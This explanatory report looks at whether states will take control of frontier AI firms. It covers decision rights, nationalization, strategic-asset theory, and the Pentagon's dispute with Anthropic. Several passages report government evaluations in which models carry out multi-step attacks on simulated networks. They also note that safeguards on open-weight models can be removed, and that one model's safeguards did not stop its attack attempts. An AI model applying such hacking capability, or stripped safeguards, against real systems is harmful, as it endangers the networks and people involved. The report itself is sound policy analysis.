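# Advanced AI as a National Security Asset: State Control and the Independence of Private AI Firms

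## What would it mean for a state to control an AI firm?

Private companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments now buy these systems for uses such as intelligence work and cyber operations, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that the systems run on. As the systems improve, officials and scholars have begun to ask whether a state can leave such companies to run themselves, and some predict that states will take the companies over. In that debate, "control" can mean anything from a safety test before a product launch to outright ownership.

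In this report, an AI firm is a private company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months without changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, used a list of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, 87 came from industry, one came from a university, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These figures are a rough guide, because Epoch AI selects the models by hand and "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". The survey attributes 50 of the models to the United States and 30 to China, while its web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. On either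 count, most of the world's leading developers are subject to the authority of the US or Chinese government.

### What a government could physically hold

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect weights from theft and estimated that those of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, which is a lot to smuggle out over a network but easy to carry out of a building. According to RAND, a thief would then need only computing power, which costs less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of output, and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

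Most frontier firms keep their models' weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to a model on the firm's machines, an arrangement that covered 45 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count. Other firms release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run or alter without the developer's permission, although some licences forbid commercial use. After publication, neither the firm nor a government can recall the copies.

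Compute, the most tangible of the ingredients, means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that officials can find chips, count them and deny people access to them, which they cannot easily do with data, algorithms or trained models. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a site of that size is hard to hide. However, AI firms often rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government that wanted a firm's compute might have to get it from the cloud company. It would also depend on Taiwan for replacements, because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

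Training data and staff know-how are harder to take. Much of the data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, as RAND notes, so a government could obtain a good deal of it without involving the firm, and seizing it would provide little that others couldn't get. Engineers can resign and take their know-how with them, including a model's architecture, which is small enough to remember.

If officials seized an AI firm's assets under a warrant, they could take the weights, a copy of the data and any chips the firm owned. They would then have a working model, but to build the next one they would need the firm's staff to work for them. Without a successor, the seized model would fall behind the frontier.

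### Decision rights

Possession is therefore a poor measure of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* breaks the matter into custody of the systems, authority over release, rules of access and "ultimate decision rights", and treats the seizure of a company as only the outer edge of a continuum. A decision right is the authority to settle a given question about a model. For an AI firm six of them matter most:

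- what the firm trains
- who may use the model
- for which purposes they may use it
- when the firm releases it
- whom the firm hires
- who profits

One party can have the authority to release a dangerous AI capability while another has the authority to approve a particular action with it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), a paper on how responsibility is divided between AI developers and their customers, treats these as separate questions and argues that duties on the developer cannot substitute for authority over the use.

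A hypothetical firm, Merrow, shows how far state control can be separated from ownership. Merrow trains frontier models, and its founders and investors own every share. A third of its revenue comes from the defence ministry, whose contract lets it use Merrow's model for any lawful purpose, even one that Merrow's own terms of use would forbid. Export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, determine which customers abroad Merrow may serve. A safety law gives an agency sixty days to test each new model and the power to block its release. Anyone with access to the model weights needs a security clearance, so Merrow has moved several foreign researchers off its core team and stopped recruiting others. When the ministry needs more computing power, the law gives it priority at the data centre Merrow rents, which delays Merrow's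 next training run.

The government now has a say in five of the six questions, and it makes the final decision on release. Only the after-tax profits remain entirely with the owners. If the government instead had none of these rules but bought a tenth of Merrow in non-voting shares, it would collect a tenth of the dividends and have no say in the firm's decisions.

Most of the constraints on Merrow let its government forbid things, such as a release or a hire. They do not let it force Merrow to build a model. Powers to compel are rarer. The closest US equivalent is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, demand information and order firms to prioritise government contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a single state-run AI programme would need, suggests that the government might use the act to take up so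 much of the available compute that nobody outside its own programme could train a frontier model. The AI firms' shareholders would still own them, but the firms would lose the first decision right on the list.

Recent American practice has touched several of the others. In July 2026 CNBC, in a report that also ran as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases, so the extent of this power is in dispute. As to profits, Washington has experimented with taking a share of the revenue from some chip exports, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector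 AI Coming to an End?*

The clearest case on hiring involves Nvidia, a chip designer that supplies the AI firms. Its chief executive resigned in November 2026, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US president and vice president pressed the directors to reinstate him between those dates. They got the outcome they wanted, though no statute gave them a vote on the matter.

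A legal right can also give a state little actual control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still helps. It adds that those people need information, independence and time as well as authority. By that standard, an agency that can veto releases but has no staff able to test a model has very little control. The paper argues that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them.

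### From regulation to ownership

Governments have many instruments for acquiring decision rights. Arranged by how far each one reaches into the firm, with an example of each, they run roughly as follows:

- Ordinary regulation sets general rules for a whole trade. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, AI included, liable for harm without proof of fault.
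- Procurement conditions bind a firm that wants the government's custom, and they lay behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over which military uses a supplier may rule out.
- Security rules restrict who may get at a sensitive technology. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against Chinese developers' renting of restricted chips in data centres abroad.
- A release veto lets officials hold back or withdraw a model, as when the US government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.
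- A minority stake makes the government a part-owner. The United States holds roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel.
- Full ownership puts the whole enterprise in the state's hands, as with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The order is not a ranking by strength, since a release veto can matter more to an AI firm than the sale of a tenth of its shares. Stakes also differ in how much control they give. In 2025 the US government took a golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, a special share that gives a government a veto over named company decisions whatever its financial stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that in mid-2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a 5% government holding in each leading AI company. Such a holding could carry a good deal of influence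 or none, depending on whether the shares came with votes, board seats or vetoes.

Nationalization is the transfer of a private firm, or a controlling share of it, to state ownership. The Manhattan Project was not nationalization, because the government ran it from the start rather than taking over a private firm. Soft nationalization is a gradual growth of state control through contracts, rules, security conditions and minority stakes, while the firm stays in private hands. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders and national-security vetoes as the beginnings of full nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. The Cairo Review calls much the same developments soft nationalization, with hard nationalization reserved for a crisis. The narrower definition of nationalization is better because it keeps state control distinct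 from ownership, which makes it possible to ask whether growing control will end in ownership.

The Cairo Review expects that growth to come in stages. A government first demands visibility through reports and model tests, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and later draws the firm into classified work and directs part of its capacity. The line between ordinary regulation and soft nationalization is a matter of judgement, but one usable sign is whether officials apply a published rule to everybody or decide case by case about a named firm or model. By that test, the European liability directive is ordinary regulation, while the Fable 5 restriction is soft nationalization.

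### State and administration, prediction and recommendation

The state is the lasting legal order: the constitution, the statutes, the courts and the offices that remain when their holders leave. An administration is the group of people who run the executive for a term. Newspapers call both "the government", but how long a form of control lasts depends on which of the two it rests on. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of large models to share safety-test results with the government. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. Similarly, *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that a later order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" changed no statute and bound no private party, and that only Congress can change the legal definition.

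An administration can still achieve much through voluntary agreements. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on how they supervise their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that followed: each company is to have an external auditor by the end of December and a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027. No law requires any of this, but Arnold & Porter warn that voluntary commitments can eventually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for firms that never signed.

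Shareholdings are an awkward case. The second Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, reported by CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve these acquisitions, although it had authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, have signalled that they will investigate. But the shares belong to the United States, so unless the government sells them, the next president will inherit them, with any votes and vetoes they carry.

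The prediction that states will seek control of AI firms is also separate from the claim that they should. Precedent and incentives bear on the first, while the second depends on who would use the power better and with what safeguards. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on the market for AI models, states the historical premise behind the prediction in sweeping terms: governments have brought every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially altered state power under their authority "in national security applications". The quoted qualifier narrows the premise considerably. One of the paper's examples is the internet, where the US government runs classified networks physically separate from the commercial one. This precedent supports a forecast about military and intelligence uses of AI, but it gives much less reason to expect officials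 to decide what an AI firm trains or what it sells to other customers.

People can also accept the prediction but dislike the outcome. Kalash, for example, thinks purely private AI is disappearing, but wants any public stake held in a ring-fenced fund, with its voting rights capped or suspended and no power over what the models may output.

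## Why might advanced AI matter to the power of states?

The forecast that states will seek control of AI firms assumes that frontier models add to national power in some way that most valuable products do not. Officials have often misjudged which technologies matter in this way. In the late 1980s, when Japan was challenging American leadership in technology, US agencies and trade bodies published dozens of lists of critical technologies, mostly without a clear idea of what made a technology critical. In 1986 Washington negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, including standard models that many countries made. Two years later an apparel company called Avtex shocked the armed forces by announcing that it was closing. It was the only maker of a rayon fibre used in their missiles and rockets. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) uses these mistakes to illustrate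 a test for deciding which goods and technologies need the attention of a country's leaders.

### A test for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe, political scientists then at Oxford, write the test as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people other than those who make or buy the asset. Companies and individual branches of the armed forces each look after their own interests, so they handle externalities badly for the country as a whole. The last factor is how far those benefits or costs favour one nation over its rivals. Its name wrongly suggests state ownership, so "rivalry" is a clearer word for it.

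Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one. ITER, a 35-nation fusion project, is important and very hard for anyone else to copy, but its discoveries will spread across countries. Even nuclear weapons can score low if the states that own them already take all their effects into account. The formula therefore measures how badly an asset needs attention from the top of government, not how dangerous it is. It is advice to leaders rather than a prediction of what they will do. Ding and Dafoe add that identifying a strategic asset does not by itself justify intervening, because officials can waste more than the market would have lost.

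The externalities come in three main kinds:

- Cumulative externalities arise where experience and scale keep newcomers out, as with stealth fighters.
- Infrastructure externalities are gains that spread through an economy or a military well beyond what the maker can charge for. Railways let workers move, factories grow and food travel.
- Dependency externalities arise where there are few suppliers and few substitutes, so that an adversary can cut off the supply. In the First World War the British blockade stopped Germany importing nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's supply.

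Oil scores highly on every count. Industry and armed forces both run on it. A few large companies dominate the trade, and the switch to oil improved both transport and navies. Countries burn so much oil that they struggle to stockpile enough to withstand an embargo. An embargo hurts only one side, so the harm is rivalrous. Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil until the American embargo of 1941, which had devastating effects on Japan's forces.

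Jet engines are strategic mainly because they are hard to learn to make. Air forces and airlines both need them, but a newcomer must spend heavily on research and go through a long period of trial and error. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, Chinese defence firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support. The know-how builds up inside particular companies in particular countries, which puts rival nations at a disadvantage.

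A frontier model has something in common with both. Ding and Dafoe, writing about AI in general before today's models existed, thought its infrastructure effects mattered most, since AI could improve work in many industries while investors collected only part of the gain. The cost of training also keeps newcomers out, and a country that relies on a foreign firm's model can lose access to it. A model that can break into computer networks puts people who never bought it at risk. These externalities are easy to find, but the other two factors, importance and rivalry, are less certain. Importance depends on what models can do for a state, and rivalry depends on whether one country can keep the benefit to itself.

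### Cyber operations

Some of the clearest measurements of what advanced AI can do come from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

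AISI also tests narrower skills, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. To track progress, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The figures for the best models are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

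The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they were built with a route to the goal, nobody defends them, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The results show that a model can complete a long attack by itself, but not how often it would beat a competent defender.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but comes from sources closer to the developers. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounted Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that had existed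 for 27 years. AISI's simulations did not test that claim.

### Intelligence, war, science and growth

Spies can also use software flaws to get into networks. In early June 2026 there were reports that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. The case for using AI to interpret the data the agency collects rests more on expectation than on measurement. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal expect AI to become more important to intelligence analysis because it can combine vast quantities of data very quickly.

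Sitaraman and Pascal also point to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where AI had already played a significant role, including in Israel's search for targets. Those examples predate the current frontier models, so they cannot show what these models add. Ding and Dafoe expect rival armies to catch up quickly in recognising objects in reconnaissance images or planning supplies, because such tools build directly on open civilian research. They think a lead may last longer in advanced weapons, because their makers have to fit AI into a much more complex system. If so, the advantage comes only partly from the firm that trains the model, with the rest coming from arms makers and the armed forces.

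The US National Security Commission on AI said in 2021 that AI was accelerating scientific breakthroughs in many fields. It warned that without action the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. Faster science adds to a country's relative power if the country keeps its discoveries secret or has industries better placed than its rivals' to exploit them. Published basic science is important and has many spillovers, but it is not strategic by Ding and Dafoe's test, because rivals can read it too.

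Economic growth could matter more than any of these, since a richer state can afford more of everything else. But Ding and Dafoe expect this growth to come slowly. If AI follows the course of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, it will take decades to spread effectively.

AI that helps to develop AI might shorten that wait, because a country with the best models could use them to build their successors sooner. Using data from the non-profit METR, AISI calculated that the length of software tasks models can complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Writing software is a large part of developing a model, but researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. In June 2026 Anthropic claimed that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. METR's measurements of software work are consistent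 with that claim but are far from proving it.

### Could a lead become decisive?

If AI did speed up its own development, a small lead might grow until no rival could catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider how other states would respond to that prospect in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed, with covert cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. In their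 view, the leading AI powers are already in this position.

This deterrent depends on several conditions. The lead must give its owner overwhelming power before anyone catches up. Rivals must recognise the danger in time, although a training run meant to achieve dominance may look much like one for a better commercial product. They must also be able to wreck a project that its owner can defend, hide or copy, and think the damage worth the retaliation. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and his co-authors believe, nobody can complete a bid for dominance, and the main danger is a war over the attempt. If sabotage is difficult, the lead may last but the deterrent fails.

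Available measurements do not show whether a lead could be decisive. A model that completes an attack on an undefended network in six out of ten attempts is far less capable than one that could disarm a nuclear power. The Cairo Review criticizes similar arguments from Anthropic on political grounds. It argues that the more strongly American firms claim both that AI could be catastrophic and that the United States must stay ahead, the more reason Beijing has to regard them as part of an American security project. Both governments might then draw their firms closer, which could leave both countries less secure.

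Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, made the more modest argument that a short lead had already been useful, even without a decisive moment. Because Anthropic reached Mythos's level of hacking ability first, it could give selected American companies time to repair their software before others had a similar model. A few months' warning could prevent a great deal of damage, though it would not make the United States dominant.

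### Spreading a technology through an economy

Some scholars doubt that being first matters so much. They think a state gains power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through its economy and armed forces, which takes factories, training and organisation as well as the invention itself. Ding and Dafoe give the example of electricity, where the steam turbine was crucial to the spread of electric power in manufacturing but arrived about a decade after the dynamo. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, at the pace people and organisations can adapt.

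Germany, for example, had an early lead in radar and more advanced sets than Britain, but its navy, which had begun the work, told the air force nothing about it. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters went up to meet it. Britain had quickly built radar into an air defence system with standard reports on the number and course of enemy aircraft.

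The US Defense Department had a similar problem with software in the 1980s, when its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variations. It tried to make Ada the standard, but the office in charge never had a budget above $7 million, the individual services resisted, and commercial software advanced much faster. An army with the world's best AI model could fail to make good use of it for similar reasons.

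The objection is persuasive for economic growth and for most military uses, but weaker for hacking. An intelligence agency can use a model for hacking with a small team and some computers, without retraining a workforce or rebuilding factories. These sources of power therefore call for different policies. A government needs AI firms to sell their models as widely as possible if it is to gain from growth, but it has reason to want few customers for a model with an unusual hacking capability, at least for a time.

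### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects to treating AI as a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* quotes Huang as answering that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. In the April 2026 interview, Patel suggested enriched uranium as a closer comparison because it has both peaceful and destructive uses. Huang called that a lousy analogy too, saying that China can make chips itself and that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips or electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

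Huang also denied that withholding Nvidia's chips would keep China from building a model like Mythos. He said China already had enough chips and researchers, and had enough energy to make up for using older chips by running more of them. He also said applications are the most important layer of the industry because the society that uses AI most will gain most from it, a view close to Ding and Dafoe's. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, where Nvidia has lost much of its market share. Patel also noticed a gap in his argument. If Chinese firms want Nvidia's chips because they are better, buying them should let those firms train stronger models or run more copies. Even if China can already run a thousand automated hackers, being able to run a million would make it more dangerous.

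Huang is right about AI as a whole. A government could keep enriched uranium away from almost everyone with little effect on ordinary life, but restricting AI in the same way would mean giving up most of its economic benefit. He is less convincing about particular capabilities. A model that is good at repairing software is probably also good at finding ways to break it, so an ordinary commercial product can have a military use its buyers never wanted. A government worried about that use can restrict one capability, or limit access to it for a few months, without treating all AI as a bomb.

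### How long does a lead last?

How much such restrictions achieve depends on how soon an equivalent model is free to download. One way to measure this lag is to find when closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* look at hacking ability. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures and compares open-weight models with earlier frontier scores.

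| Source | Open-weight models measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
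| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The gap may be longer than 93 days. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, and a correction of that size would turn three months into about six. That factor may be too high, though, because private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

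A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can manage tasks only about a third to a little over half as long. A joint British and American test in the summer of 2026 found a gap at least as wide. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Still, Kimi K3, whose weights are published, finished the simulated attack once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it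 from trying. Only months earlier, no model could finish that attack reliably.

The lag also depends partly on what governments and firms do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips in Asian data centres and better defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Raschka's December figure doesn't show the lag widening, but it is too early for a rule made in November to have had much effect on finished models.

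The measured lag means that a government controlling a closed model has exclusive use of its capabilities for months, perhaps three to seven at present. AISI regards that interval as time for defenders to prepare. Once an open-weight model catches up, people can run their own copies and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or ban them. Washington could forbid Amazon to publish the next Ergo, but it has no such authority over Moonshot AI. Price is little obstacle either. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison. Running many copies still requires many chips, so a government that has lost exclusive use of a capability can still limit how widely a rival uses it.

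## If AI is that powerful, can a state tolerate independent AI firms?

A few months' lead in AI helps a government only if the firm that holds the lead lets the government use its technology. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it can bar the government and its contractors from using the product. The order dismayed even people who thought that no company should have a veto over the armed forces. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, March 2026) that such a clash was predictable if AI is as powerful as its makers claim.

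### The argument from power

Thompson starts from international law, which he calls fake because no body above the states can enforce it. His argument then has four premises:

1. Law rests on power. A rule matters only as far as somebody can enforce it.
2. Some capabilities limit even a strong state's freedom of action. The United States was attacking Iran when Thompson wrote, but it could not do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
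3. AI is on its way to becoming such a capability, by its makers' own account.
4. A state will not tolerate an independent source of power that openly seeks to escape its control.

It follows that a state will not let a private firm set the terms on which the state uses AI. In Thompson's view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei, its chief executive. Thompson grants that current models do not rival the US military, but he is arguing from where the technology seems to be heading. The government could act as he predicts even if AI companies are exaggerating, provided that officials believe them.

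Thompson's (2026) follow-up, *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros*, added that the government is only one of an AI firm's many customers. He still expected the government to demand control of a sufficiently powerful technology, and to use coercion if its buying power was not enough. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up the same argument and describes the dispute as a struggle between the corporation and the nation-state for ultimate power in society.

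Thompson says he was making a prediction, not endorsing what the government did. In an interview on TBPN, a live technology talk show, he said that the essay was "not a normative article" and that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable to those with power, not to himself. He shared Anthropic's worry about surveillance, wanted Congress to legislate on it, and wished he had included a caveat. Readers had some reason to miss the distinction, because the essay also states some of Thompson's own preferences, including that the US government should hold such power rather than Amodei. A newsletter by Sharp and Thompson (2026) then summarised the essay by calling Anthropic's position "intolerable" without saying to whom. The blogger Gruber (2026) read the essay as a case against rule by corporations, while Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, called it a case for fascism.

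The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) agrees that powerful actors often behave as Thompson describes, but objects that Thompson slips from describing their behaviour to telling people to accept it. The objection is fair, but it does not weaken Thompson's forecast.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argues that governments *should* have the last word. Thompson quotes him with approval but keeps his own argument separate. Luckey thinks elected leaders, not executives, should regulate the armed forces. Even a contract term as simple as a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian, and he doesn't want the supplier involved in that decision. Wiblin accepts that this could justify ending a contract, but he denies that democracy requires people to work on projects they oppose or face ruin. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans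 were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to want the military free of them.

### The industry's own comparisons

The third premise depends heavily on what AI firms say about themselves. Amodei's January 2026 North Korea comparison was about chip exports to China, but Thompson applied it to private companies in the US. He wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it.

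The venture capital firm a16z made the same point with a thought experiment about a company called McBombalds, which makes nuclear weapons with a kill switch. The company keeps its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switch, and assures everyone that its executives are trustworthy. a16z suggests that if Amodei is right about AI, Americans already live in that world, though it concedes that the right response is not obvious.

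Anthropic has also used a milder comparison, suggesting in its frontier safety roadmap that the most advanced systems might need governance closer to that of nuclear energy or finance than to today's approach to software. This suggests a different kind of control, since American power companies own and run nuclear plants under government licence. Amodei earlier favoured rules that only made firms disclose their safety practices, but he now writes that the risks are "clearly here" and calls for binding regulation. A firm can ask for rules that bind the whole industry without accepting that one department may dictate its contracts.

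Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a half stake in the large AI companies. In June 2026 David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, blamed the way the companies talked about AI for the appeal of public ownership. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on chief executives who had advertised AI's dangers without explaining its benefits. But Sacks did not support the bill. He warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that had already begun, and that it could bring a Chinese-style social credit system to the United States.

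Fortune (2026) reported that in the same week Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said momentum was with those who wanted to nationalize the AI firms. He had been warning other technology executives of this for six months.

Sacks's remark concerns a different cause from Thompson's argument, though it is often taken as support for it. Sacks picked out claims about mass job losses, not weapons. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may demand a share of the firms' profits whether or not a model could ever threaten an army. Sacks has also rejected the nuclear comparison. He told Hewitt and Patterson that AI is "quite different than nuclear weapons" because consumers can use the best models on their phones, though he acknowledged that it has military uses.

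### May a state punish a refusal?

Dean Ball, the best-known critic of the Pentagon's action, had advised the Trump White House on AI and was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan, according to Klein in *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarises his view that threatening a company's existence over a contract dispute violates basic principles of American government. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes him calling the affair part of a "death rattle of the old republic".

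In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel says he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms himself if he had been defence secretary, and that the government had every right to buy elsewhere. But he objects to the government's attempt to destroy a business because it would not sell on the government's terms. He argues that the United States wants to beat China in AI partly because the Chinese state does not let private companies refuse it.

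Ball and Patel describe what a state bound by law may do, whereas Thompson predicts what states will do. There is also a factual problem with reasoning from international law to domestic law. No court can make the United States obey a treaty against its will, but American courts can strike down an official's order, and other officials usually comply. Thompson's essay contains evidence that the law matters. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from the cloud providers that run its models. Thompson pointed out that the statute covered only work under government contracts, so Amazon could go on hosting Anthropic's models for everybody else. That limit potentially determined whether Anthropic would lose some customers or be unable to operate.

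Thompson would answer that laws last only as long as people agree to follow them, and that the final say belongs to whoever can use force successfully. That is true of every law, including those that governments obey for centuries, so it helps little in predicting when a government will break one. Still, governments do not always feel bound by the law. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* doubts that this Defense Department would keep to its own formula of "all legal uses". It adds that officials had shown they could not use the supply chain law responsibly, and that this was reason enough to repeal it.

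A government can also hurt a company without breaking the law. Patel notes that federal agencies control permits for the power plants that new data centres need, enforce antitrust law, and have contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Officials could make cutting ties with Anthropic an unspoken condition of those contracts, which Anthropic might find hard to prove in court. One can therefore expect state pressure without sharing Thompson's bleak view of law, though his more drastic option, destroying the firm, probably does depend on that view.

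### Private weapons, satellites and chips

North Korea can deter an attack because it has an army and territory as well as nuclear weapons. An AI firm has no army or territory. Its staff are subject to the government's laws, the police can arrest its executives, and it often rents the computers that run its models. A firm's very capable model therefore does not limit the state's freedom of action the way a foreign nuclear arsenal does, unless the firm is prepared to use the model against the state and can do so without being stopped or punished.

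A supplier can limit a state in a more ordinary way, by withdrawing something the state relies on. Patel imagines Elon Musk negotiating with a future Democratic administration over the military's use of Starlink, his satellite internet service, and reserving the right to cut off access if the military fights an unjust war or one that Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no military could accept this clause, even though it sounds reasonable, because it would give a contractor a kill switch on equipment that soldiers depend on.

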